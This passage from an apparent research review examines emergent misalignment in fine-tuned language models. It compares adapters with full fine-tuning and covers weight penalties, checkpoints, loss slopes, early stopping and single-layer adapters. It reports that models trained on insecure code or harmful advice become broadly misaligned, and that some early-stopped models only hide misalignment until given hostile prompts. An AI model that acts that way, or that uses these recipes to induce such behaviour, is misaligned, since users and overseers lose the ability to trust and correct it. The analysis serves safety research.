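*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared how the two methods change a model's weight matrices. It used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components that each map one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Full fine-tuning left the ten strongest components of each matrix nearly unchanged. Adapters added strong new components, called intruder dimensions in the paper, that resembled none of the original ones. In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter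 trained on mathematics had none.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. When they weakened original components of similar strength instead, forgetting increased. Adapters usually forgot less than fully trained models, even when both had learned the task equally well, but adapters trained at high learning rates acquired more intruder dimensions and forgot more. Fixing alpha at 8, rather than the usual twice the rank, also led to more forgetting at the same task accuracy.

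None of these papers measured misalignment. The closest equivalent in ordinary fine-tuning is forgetting, which is also a change outside the trained task. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code, full fine-tuning produced less broad misalignment than adapters did, whereas one would expect it to produce more if such misalignment were mainly the loss of earlier safety training.

### The same data with both methods

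Drake and Eberstadt trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on the same examples in the same format for one epoch, either using rank-32 adapters or updating all the weights. They paired each insecure-code run with a run on secure code. The table gives broad misalignment rates as a share of all answers. The rates are for the instruct model, except in the last two rows, which average the base and instruct models. The secure-code rates are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

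| Training data | Rank-32 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Secure code | about 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | not measured | 22.12% |
| Good medical advice | not measured | 1.00% |
| Risky financial advice | not measured | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports | not measured | 6.4% |

With adapters, insecure code raised the instruct model's misalignment rate by 3.31 percentage points over secure code (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28). With full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.16 points, and the interval, −0.06 to 0.47, includes zero. The interval for adapters is wide because it accounts for variation between the eight questions as well as between answers. The pattern was the same in the base model, at lower rates (1.84% with adapters and 0.06% with full fine-tuning), so the contrast does not depend on prior alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt repeated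 the comparison with four seeds, and the rate after full fine-tuning on insecure code stayed near zero in all four.

Because code replies could hide a misaligned disposition, Drake and Eberstadt also measured misalignment in coherent prose answers alone, across three learning rates (1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁵) and one to three epochs. The rate never rose above 1.6%. The run with the lowest learning rate is the most informative because it gave the most coherent prose answers, 429. About seven of them were misaligned, a rate of 1.6% (95% interval roughly 0.8% to 3.3%). The rank-32 adapter in the rank ladder gave 6.6% on the same measure, so the shift into code replies does not account for the difference between full fine-tuning and adapters.

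Full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment from spreading. After training on bad medical advice, the base model gave misaligned answers 21.25% of the time, about as often as the instruct model. After training on good medical advice, both did so 1% of the time or less. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Turner and colleagues had already misaligned models of up to 14 billion parameters by full fine-tuning on openly harmful advice. These results do not explain why full fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour learned from medical advice but not from code.

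### Explicit harm and the size of the update

The medical answers are more openly harmful than the code, which may partly explain the difference, but more explicit data does not always produce more misalignment. From least to most explicit, as rated, the datasets gave these rates of broad misalignment under full training, averaged over the base and instruct models: 0.1% for insecure code, 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice and 6.4% for extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that explicitness does not govern the outcome. It may still have some effect, since there was only one run per model and dataset, and the datasets also differ in subject.

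Another possibility is that full fine-tuning simply changes the model more. With more movement available, training might find a narrow solution that a smaller change could not reach. Drake and Eberstadt tested this with L2-SP, a penalty that makes it costly for the weights to move away from their starting values. Training then minimises

loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their values before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a large update were the reason for the narrow outcome, a penalty that kept the update small should bring broad misalignment back.

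| λ | Broad misalignment | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 10⁻² | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Broad misalignment stayed low at every penalty strength, and Drake and Eberstadt infer that the structure of the update matters and its size does not. The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because even the mildest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, and the stronger ones cut it to zero. These models had largely failed to learn the habit, so their results don't show how broadly misaligned a model becomes when it learns the habit through a small update. Testing that would require values of λ below 10⁻⁴, low enough that the model still writes insecure code.

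The small rise in the broad rate is also hard to interpret. Out of 800 answers, the number misaligned rose from one without the penalty to nine with the strongest penalty, which is more than sampling chance would usually produce. But the penalised models gave many more coherent answers, so more of their answers could count as misaligned, and their rates are close to the 1.00% found after fine-tuning on good medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt applied the penalty only to insecure code, so no secure-code run shows what the background rate would have been.

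### The run at successive checkpoints

The rate could also have peaked earlier in a run and fallen to a low level by the end. Full fine-tuning might first strengthen a general disposition to misbehave, because that lowers the loss quickly, and later replace it with something more specific. To check for this, Drake and Eberstadt saved the model at eight points in the run and tested 800 answers from each version. They did the same for a run on secure code.

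| Step | Broad, insecure data | Broad, secure data | Insecure code, insecure data | Insecure code, secure data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.75% | 0.88% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| 37 | 0.25% | 0.00% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
| 67 | 0.38% | 0.12% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| 123 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.6% | 17.2% |
| 224 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 410 | 0.12% | 0.38% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
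| final | 0.12% | 0.00% | 10.8% | 9.7% |

No peak appears. The secure-code run matches the highest value, at step 11, so the insecurity of the code does not explain it. The model was also still answering mostly in prose at that step (only 159 of its 800 answers were code), so the switch to code cannot be concealing misalignment there. The ratio between successive checkpoint steps is nearly constant, which would put the end of the run near step 750 and the batch size at eight. If so, the model had seen only about 90 examples by step 11, which left little time for an earlier peak. Adapters can change abruptly during a run, so it matters when their training stops, but no stopping point stands out in this run.

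Drake and Eberstadt also take the trajectory as evidence that, from the start, full fine-tuning builds a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code instead of learning broad misalignment. The last two columns of the table give only weak support for this. By the end, the model trained on secure code wrote insecure code almost as often as the model trained on insecure code, and at step 123 it did so more often.

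The average security score of the code separates the two runs somewhat better. From step 20 onwards, the model trained on secure code scored 4 to 15 points higher out of 100 than the one trained on insecure code, although its own score also fell sharply, from 73.1 to 37.2. Much of the measured change in both runs may come from learning to reply with short programs, whose security is poor whichever code the model was trained on. It is therefore unclear how much the fully fine-tuned model learned to write insecure code in particular, and how far its low rate of broad misalignment reflects learning that stayed narrow.

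### The slope of the training loss

Drake and Eberstadt base their explanation on the slope of the training loss along the misalignment direction. In the 32B instruct model, the slope on insecure code was −0.52 before fine-tuning, so strengthening the misaligned disposition lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, and shifting the activations either way along the direction changed the loss by no more than 0.01. They conclude that full fine-tuning made the misaligned disposition redundant, because the weights now lower the loss in another way.

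A slope near zero has two possible causes, though. Training may have found another solution, or it may already have strengthened the disposition as far as was useful. The fully trained model's behaviour suggests the first, as do its activations, which moved slightly away from the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt give no slope for a model after adapter training, which a comparison between the methods would need.

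They also measured the size of the slope after full fine-tuning on each of the four datasets.

| Training data | Size of slope after training | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The two columns rise together, whereas the explicitness ratings do not follow the same order. Four items would fall into a given order by chance once in 24 times, so the match is suggestive at best, and Drake and Eberstadt call the result tentative. The slopes are also of limited use as a forecast, because Drake and Eberstadt take each one from the finished model, and by then one could ask that model the eight questions directly.

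A further difficulty is that full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also misaligned the 7B model, but the slope afterwards was only 0.013. Drake and Eberstadt answer that misalignment can arise at 7B without the disposition being a useful shortcut, and they warn that slopes from models of different sizes cannot be compared directly. But they give the same explanation for the medical result at 32B, where the slope was the largest of the four.

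### Two routes to broad misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt use these results to build an account with two variables: the distance between the solution to the training task and the region of broadly misaligned behaviour, and the capacity of the training method.

| | Adapter (low capacity) | Full fine-tuning (high capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| Far from broad misalignment (insecure code) | Broad: training reuses an existing disposition | Narrow: training builds a specific solution |
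| Near to it (bad medical advice) | Broad (predicted) | Broad: the task itself leads there |

Fine-tuning may produce broad misalignment by two routes. In the first, proposed for low-rank adapters, training reuses a disposition the model already has. In the second, a model that learns to give harmful medical advice has already moved close to general harmfulness, so extra capacity does not keep the misalignment narrow. On this account, misalignment stays narrow only when a high-capacity method is used on a task far from general harmfulness.

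The account fits the measured cells, but this is expected because Drake and Eberstadt devised it to explain them. Its weak point is distance, which they tried to measure geometrically. The 95% interval for the difference between medical advice and code ran from 0.0002 to 0.036, which barely excludes zero. They therefore treat distance as an intuition and rely on the loss slope as evidence. Without an independent measure of distance, one could call a task near because it produced broad misalignment, then use the task's nearness to explain that misalignment.

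A rank-32 adapter should have ample capacity to learn six thousand specific code examples. At 500 tokens each, the examples would total 3 million tokens. Thinking Machines calculate that a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers, so a rank-32 adapter has about 96 million, and one for a 32-billion-parameter model has more. Biderman and colleagues did find ranks of 16 to 64 insufficient for programming, but they used far more data and wanted the model to solve new problems, which is harder. If capacity matters at rank 32, it is probably in the weaker sense that a higher rank makes a specific solution easier to reach.

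Drake and Eberstadt did not test adapters on medical advice, which is still the most obvious gap in their design. They ran no adapters on the financial or sports data either. The financial-advice runs of Rao and colleagues make the predicted broad result plausible, and Saxena trained adapters on bad medical advice at the same rank, alpha and learning rate as Drake and Eberstadt. Neither result can be compared directly with the 22% from full training, because the models and datasets differ. Drake and Eberstadt also mention Soligo and colleagues' comparison of the two methods, which used openly harmful text and a 14B model but not insecure code. Training one model on both kinds of data with both methods, using the same test throughout, would show whether the effect of the method depends on the data.

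### The case of GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model became broadly misaligned. The Qwen results suggest that the misalignment should have stayed narrow. Broad misalignment appeared across three seeds, and also in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

Drake and Eberstadt reply that distance depends on the model. They suggest that insecure code may lie close enough to broad misalignment in GPT-4o for the second route to apply, but that it lies far away in Qwen2.5-32B. They point out that this agrees with the mixing experiments by Wang and colleagues. Those experiments show that code is a weaker influence than health advice in GPT-4o, but not that code is close to broad misalignment in absolute terms. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that they cannot measure the distance in GPT-4o and offer the explanation as a hypothesis.

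The two experiments also differ in their data. Wang and colleagues kept the original programming requests but asked GPT-4o to write new insecure answers to them. These answers could affect a model differently from the original ones. Fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the new answers would test this without access to GPT-4o's weights.

The pattern is even less regular across other models. At 7B and 14B, for example, misalignment stayed flat as adapter rank changed. In Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code doubled the rate of the narrow habit, from about 10% to 21%, while broad misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Because the account allows distance to vary from model to model, it can fit most such results after the fact, but it cannot yet predict how a new model will respond. Drake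 and Eberstadt warn against assuming that full fine-tuning on covert data will be safe in another model.

### Were both methods equally well tuned?

The adapters were trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and the fully fine-tuned models with 2 × 10⁻⁵. Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines both found that adapters do best at about ten times the best learning rate for full fine-tuning. By that rule, the adapters' rate should have been about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 20 times higher than it was.

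Accounting for the scaling factor makes the comparison less lopsided. Thinking Machines show that, under Adam, multiplying alpha by a number has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate of the matrix B by that number. Their adapters set alpha to 32 and divide it by the rank, which gives a multiplier of 1 at rank 32. Drake and Eberstadt's multiplier is 11.3, so their run corresponds to one in the Thinking Machines set-up where B learns at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and A at 10⁻⁵. B's rate is about half of what the rule suggests, and A's is a twentieth. The adapters were therefore not far from the recommended setting at the start of training, when only B matters, but later they were slower than recommended to adjust which inputs they respond to.

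The full runs still appear to have changed the model more. Without a penalty, only 59% of answers were coherent after full training on insecure code, against 92% for the rank-32 adapter in the rank ladder, and the activations shifted further from those of the original model. Two findings count against the explanation that gentle training produces broad misalignment and strong training a narrow habit, whatever the method. The fully trained model with the lowest learning rate in the grid still showed much less misalignment than the adapters. Also, none of the eight checkpoints from a full training run was broadly misaligned, although the model passes through every stage from barely changed to heavily changed during the run.

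Drake and Eberstadt varied the learning rate and the number of epochs only for full fine-tuning, so nobody has tested how changing them for the adapter would affect this comparison. With a higher learning rate or more epochs, an adapter might become narrower, if a specific solution takes time to learn. It might also become more misaligned, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found that high learning rates make adapters disturb the rest of the model more. The learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is largely conventional. Saxena took it from the configuration of Turner and colleagues, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses it, with the same rank, alpha and scaling rule, for eight models and thirteen datasets. Because these studies share the same rate, their agreement cannot show whether the adapter results depend on it.

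## Learning rate, epochs and when training stops

Two runs with the same learning rate and number of epochs can change a model by very different amounts. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. If every step moves the weight in the same direction, it ends up about the sum of the learning rates away from where it started. Real runs fall between this case and one where the directions are random, so that most of the movement cancels and the weight has typically moved about √n times the learning rate after n steps.

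The sum of the learning rates also depends on the batch size, which sets the number of steps in an epoch. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁵, one epoch on 6,000 examples adds up to 0.0075 in batches of 8 (750 steps) but only 0.00047 in batches of 128 (47 steps). A paper could describe both runs as one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, even though their sums differ sixteenfold. Larger batches average out some of the gradient noise, so fewer of their steps cancel each other out, but this is unlikely to make up the whole difference.

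Most runs also lower the learning rate during training. A linear decay to zero halves the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a rate that starts at 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ moves the weights about as far as a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵. Adding epochs to such a run slows the decay, which raises the learning rate during the first epoch. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used the constant rate for their longer runs, which kept the first epoch's updates comparable to those in the shorter runs.

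Models are harder to compare when both the learning rate and the number of epochs differ. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used two epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to produce emergent misalignment in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. It used seven epochs for its 70-billion-parameter models and gives the learning rates for that size only as a range, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the data, batch size and schedule were the same, the learning rate summed over all training steps would be 1.75 to 17.5 times as large for the 70-billion-parameter models as for the smaller ones.

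The same difficulty affects claims that some models resist misalignment. Saxena trained Gemma 3 12B for three epochs instead of one because it needed more training than his Qwen and Llama models, and he suggests that its alignment may be stronger. But he used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for all three models, and the best rate varies between models, so this rate may have been low for Gemma. The runs were also short. At a batch size of 16, an epoch on his small medical dataset takes 78 steps, so Gemma trained for 234 steps, about half as many as a single epoch on Drake and Eberstadt's larger medical dataset would take at that batch size.

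### Stopping before misalignment appears

If a model learns to write insecure code before it becomes broadly misaligned, a developer could stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, usually with two seeds. They chose each model's learning rate by a rule of thumb. They report saving a checkpoint every five steps, but most of the steps they list are multiples of four.

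At each checkpoint they compared the two versions of the model on their 240 unfinished sentences, with three completions per sentence. They called a checkpoint safe if the difference in average alignment score was not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05), and found the last safe one in each run. Seven of 23 comparisons ended in significant misalignment. The table shows how long each of those seven runs stayed safe and how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had by then. The last column applies the same rule to TruthfulQA scores.

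| Model | Last safe step, alignment | Task learned by then | Last safe step, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100.0% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% | no significant decline |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% | no significant decline |
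| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%. The pattern is clearest in the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run. By step 8, the model had learned nearly all it would learn about writing insecure code, and its alignment score had stayed close to that of the secure-code model. The score then fell sharply, and the remaining four-fifths of the run added little to the skill but nearly all of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining.

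The last safe step ranges from 8 to 36, and in Qwen3-235B it was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. A developer therefore can't look up a safe number of steps or reuse one from an earlier run. Early stopping requires alignment tests throughout every run, and under this definition it also requires a second run on harmless data for comparison.

### What the criterion for a safe checkpoint allows

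A difference that is not statistically significant need not be zero, and the rule can pass one checkpoint as safe while failing another with a smaller gap. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results at the end of training, gaps of 0.99 and 1.34 points on the ten-point alignment scale were not significant (p = 0.051 and 0.205), while a gap of 1.02 points in another model was (p < 0.001).

The p-value for the 1.34-point gap also suggests that few of the model's answers counted. Three completions of 240 sentences make 720 per model. Scores between 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of at most about 5, so the standard error of the difference between two groups of 720 is at most

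5 × √(2/720) ≈ 0.26

and a gap of 1.34 would be at least five standard errors from zero. A p-value of 0.205 instead implies a standard error of about 1.06. If the two groups were equal in size, each could have had no more than about 45 scored completions. The likely reason is that Schreiber and Goldstein left out answers that the judge had marked as code.

This affects early stopping because training on code makes code replies more common. That leaves fewer answers to score and makes the test less able to detect misalignment, so a late checkpoint could pass only because too few answers were scored. The rule accepts gaps of up to about 0.4 points when the standard error is 0.2, and up to 2.1 points when it is 1.06. The published list of safe checkpoints doesn't include the gaps or the number of scored answers. The result for the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run doesn't depend on the rule in this way,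 because its curve shows the gap staying near zero.

A stricter rule would set a tolerable gap in advance, say half a point, and accept a checkpoint only if the whole confidence interval lay below it. Noise in the measurement would then make a checkpoint less likely to be accepted, instead of more likely. Changing the measure would not solve the problem, since all 23 verdicts stayed the same when Schreiber and Goldstein compared the share of answers scoring below 3 instead of the average scores.

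They also tested early-stopped models with hostile system prompts (instructions a model receives before the user's question). The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45% of the time when told to be evil, compared with 36% for the secure-code model and 74% for the fully trained one. In Qwen3-235B, the early-stopped model reached 43–48% under three hostile or code-related prompts, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure-code model. Schreiber and Goldstein infer that stopping early prevented misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only suppressed its expression in Qwen3-235B. An early-stopped model can therefore show little misalignment in the ordinary test and still be much easier to misalign than its control.

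### GPT-4o at a lower learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early. They tried to imitate checkpoints by training on successive pieces of the dataset, but small pieces had no measurable effect and large ones skipped over the transition. Instead they reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in average alignment score between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points.

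The 76.5% is based on average scores, so it does not mean that the model gave 76.5% fewer misaligned answers. The starting gap is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o scores 77.0% on the same test after fine-tuning on insecure code and 90.4% after fine-tuning on secure code, a gap of only 1.34 points on the ten-point scale. If the gap started at 1.34, a remaining gap of 0.56 would be a reduction of 58%.

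The remaining gap of 0.56 points is probably not due to chance. The effect size that the paper reports for GPT-4o implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With 720 completions per model, the gap is more than four standard errors from zero. This model would therefore fail the test that Schreiber and Goldstein apply to their checkpoints.

If OpenAI's service uses an optimiser like Adam, the reduced rate moved the weights about 3% as far as the default. The model still learned nearly the whole task, which suggests that the default rate is far higher than the task needs, or that the security score levels off early. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate and did not compare it with a shorter run at the default rate. Their estimate that a search over several rates would remove 85–95% of the misalignment is extrapolated from the open models.

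### Medical advice

Early stopping worked much less well on reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became significantly misaligned on the 240 sentences. For 11 models, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. By their last safe checkpoint, the 11 models had made 38.6% of their eventual progress on average, and none had reached 90%.

Schreiber and Goldstein compare this 38.6% with the 93% for code, but the code figure is based on the security of the model's programs and the medical figure on the fall in training loss. A model can have nearly finished learning a skill while its loss is still falling, so part of the difference may come from the change of measure. Counting training steps avoids this problem, and the onset is also much earlier for medical advice by this count, at steps 1 to 4 compared with 8 to 36 for code.

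The test is closer to the medical training data. Several of its unfinished sentences concern human safety and harm to others, as reckless medical advice does, so a model could score badly on them without having changed on topics far from its training. TruthfulQA is less similar to the medical data, and on it the medical runs look more like the code runs. Seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and four of the six that had a safe checkpoint had completed at least 90% of the fall in loss by that checkpoint.

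### Training loss as a guide to misalignment

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with training loss instead of with skill at the task. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets, including insecure code and bad medical, financial and car-maintenance advice. In most cases, models with lower loss on the training data gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. Harmfulness rose roughly as the logarithm of the fall in loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparisons between datasets often overlook this relationship. If one dataset produces more misalignment than another, the model may have learned it more thoroughly at the chosen learning rate.

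Zhang and colleagues then looked for exceptions to this pattern. A model could in principle reach the same low loss by learning to give the bad advice without changing the rest of its behaviour. Changing how the learning rate rises and falls during a run might lead training to such a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps under two families of schedule. One followed a cosine curve, with or without restarts, after a warm-up of 5, 30 or 80 steps. The other raised and lowered the rate in repeated cycles of three different shapes. They ran both families at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

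They looked for exceptions by taking every pair of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score, and recording the largest difference in score. The table gives that difference on their 100-point harmlessness scale.

| Number of test questions | Questions about harm | General user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15.72 | 18.76 |
| 50 | 9.55 | 10.18 |
| 100 | 4.92 | 8.71 |
| 200 | – | 4.05 |
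| 320 | 2.14 | – |

With few questions, some runs seem much better aligned than their loss would predict. With more questions, the largest such gap shrinks to between two and four points. Noise would produce this pattern, because chance tends to inflate the largest of many differences, and adding questions reduces that effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the schedules found a meaningfully better solution.

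Across these runs, loss only partly predicted harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.75 on the 320 questions about harm and 0.51 on the 200 general questions. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that loss accounted for, which was 56% on the harm questions and 26% on the general questions. Most of the variation between runs on the general questions therefore had other sources, including noise in the scores.

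The schedules may also have been too similar to test the idea properly, with training following almost the same path each time. At a given learning rate, the cyclic schedules produced nearly identical loss curves, and the cosine schedules started differently but ended at similar losses. Zhang and colleagues also varied the schedule only for financial advice, where a narrow solution is hard to find, since Drake and Eberstadt got a broadly misaligned model even with full fine-tuning. The same experiment on insecure code would be more likely to produce a narrow solution.

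### Whether the two findings conflict

Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appears after the model learns the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it rises as the model fits the training data more closely. These results are compatible if the model keeps fitting the data after it has learned the task. The security score can stop changing once the model reliably writes insecure code, while the loss keeps falling as the model learns the style and exact wording of the examples. Stopping early would then mean stopping at a higher loss, where Zhang and colleagues would also expect less misalignment.

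The significance test could also make a gradual rise look like a late onset. Suppose the gap grows steadily from zero to 1.2 points over 40 steps and the test can detect only gaps above 0.6. The last safe checkpoint would then be at step 20, although the gap grew at the same rate before and after it. This may explain some of the seven code runs, but not the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, where the gap stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

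The studies also used different data and models. Zhang and colleagues tested schedules on openly harmful advice. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, misalignment appeared almost immediately when the advice was openly harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein's two models with significant misalignment on both seeds had more than 200 billion parameters, while the largest model Zhang and colleagues used had 32 billion.

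The GPT-4o and financial-advice results differ on what a low learning rate achieves. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that slower optimisation may allow a model to find a narrower solution. If so, a model trained at a low rate would be better aligned than one trained at a high rate to the same loss. The financial-advice runs show no such advantage between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, although a threefold change is small compared with the 33-fold reduction for GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein had no training loss to compare for GPT-4o, so they could not tell a narrower solution from a less thorough fit. Training an open model on insecure code at several widely spaced rates, and comparing alignment at equal loss and equal security scores, would distinguish these explanations.

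### The order in which behaviours change

Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change during fine-tuning into kinds of behaviour and tracked when each one shifted. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, style and persona change first and alignment last. However, the summary gives two versions of the result. In one, alignment makes up about 3% of the total change in behaviour, which doesn't establish when it changes. In the other, alignment degrades at 97% of training. If alignment did hold until then, stopping early would lose almost no training, but the window for doing so would be very short. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs, the last safe checkpoint came about halfway through training on average.

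Schreiber and Goldstein propose that behaviours close to the training task change before distant ones. Handing over insecure code without a warning resembles deception, so truthfulness should suffer before general alignment. Two of their results fit this. Thirteen runs became less truthful, while seven became broadly misaligned. Truthfulness also correlated much more strongly with progress on the task than alignment did (0.62 on average, compared with 0.07).

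The timing in individual runs does not fit so well. Five runs declined significantly on both measures. Alignment failed the test first in three of them, both failed together in one, and truthfulness failed first only in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. That run failed the truthfulness test after step 3, when it had learned 5.9% of the task, but passed the alignment test until step 36. A developer who tested only alignment would have accepted a checkpoint that had been less truthful than its control for most of the run. In a Llama-3.1-70B run, truthfulness failed after step 12, before the model had made measurable progress on the task, so early stopping could not have helped.

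Small differences in timing may not mean much, because the two tests differ in their power to detect a change. In two other runs, the model still passed the truthfulness test at step 40 of 43 but counted as less truthful at the end. A change this late probably reflects noise near the threshold.

Internal measurements could in principle show when to stop training without repeatedly questioning the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger that detects misalignment during training from the direction of the weight updates, so far only in 7B models. Rao and colleagues had less success with the model's activations. As they cycled between training on risky and safe financial advice, the activations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so the drift did not predict either change.

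### When training continues

A low rate of misalignment after one epoch may not last. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, with and without a penalty on internal features linked to misalignment. After one epoch without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With a strong penalty, 2.8% were misaligned, although 12% were incoherent. Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs, even with a strong penalty still in place.

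The penalty had blocked one way of lowering the loss, but with longer training the model seems to have lowered it in other ways. This is to be expected if broad misalignment helps the model fit the data, as the relation between loss and misalignment suggests. A test after one epoch therefore cannot distinguish a method that prevents misalignment from one that delays it. Nor can it show which of these a low learning rate does, since a lower rate changes the model less in the same number of steps. Schreiber and Goldstein did not continue the low-rate GPT-4o run to see whether its alignment held.

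Whether misalignment keeps growing with more epochs can depend on the training method. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* studied how a misaligned teacher model passes its misalignment to a student through harmless-looking answers. When the student trained on the teacher's answers by ordinary fine-tuning, its misalignment levelled off by the second epoch. When the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token, misalignment was still rising in the third. The results were broadly similar at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, a much wider range than in the schedule experiments. Because the training answers contained no open harm, these results do not show how learning rate affects a model that trains directly on bad examples.

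## Which layers and matrices are trained

The standard recipe puts adapters on every linear layer. Experimenters can also train a single layer, or only one kind of matrix, and leave the rest unchanged. In one coding model with 64 layers, training a single layer caused broad misalignment at some depths but not others.

### What a layer contains

A transformer carries one vector per token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice:

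h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (the feed-forward block) works on each token separately. In Qwen and Llama models, attention has four matrices (query, key, value and output) and the MLP has three (gate, up and down). The output and down matrices write into the residual stream, so an adapter on either adds its vector there directly. An adapter on any of the other five changes what the layer computes before it writes to the residual stream.

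Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, and the standard recipe attaches seven adapters to each, or 448 in total. Training a single layer uses at most seven. All layers have the same shape, so rank 32 on one layer gives half as many trainable parameters as rank 1 on all of them. The other 63 layers keep their weights, but those after the trained layer receive a changed input. For example, a change at layer 21 passes through 43 unmodified layers before the model produces a word.

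### Adapters on a single layer

In the Alignment Forum post that extracted steering vectors from adapters, the experimenters trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the original insecure code with an adapter on a single layer (21, 31, 41 or 51), trying ranks 4 and 32 at each. Training layer 21 or 41 produced strong misalignment, layer 31 moderate misalignment and layer 51 almost none. Misalignment was generally stronger at rank 32. Every adapter made the model less coherent, especially those at layer 21, which sometimes made it write unrequested code.

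Training one layer can therefore be enough to cause misalignment, and since the later layers were untouched, they must already have been able to turn the altered signal into misaligned answers. The differences between layers are less certain. The experiment covers four layers and one training set, and its results are shown as scatter plots of GPT-4o's scores, without misalignment rates. GPT-4o tends to give round scores, and many answers scored exactly 50 for coherence. The usual rule includes these answers, but Rao and colleagues require a score above 50, so a misalignment rate calculated from the plots could depend on which cutoff is used. Layer 51 may also have had little effect because its adapter learned less of the data, but the post gives no training losses to check this.

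The stronger effect at rank 32 and Drake and Eberstadt's finding that misalignment fell as rank rose may both hold. Even a rank-32 adapter on one layer is smaller than the smallest adapter they tested, if both cover the same matrices. Misalignment could first rise with adapter size, because a tiny adapter barely learns the data, and then fall once the adapter is large enough to learn a more specific solution. Nobody has tested the whole range of adapter sizes in one model.

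### Steering vectors from the adapters

The experimenters then tried to replace each rank-32 adapter with a fixed vector. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task and took the difference between their activations at the trained layer for each token. No earlier layer had changed, so each difference is exactly what the adapter contributed at that token. They averaged the differences that pointed in the most similar directions, scaled the average and added it to the original model's activations.

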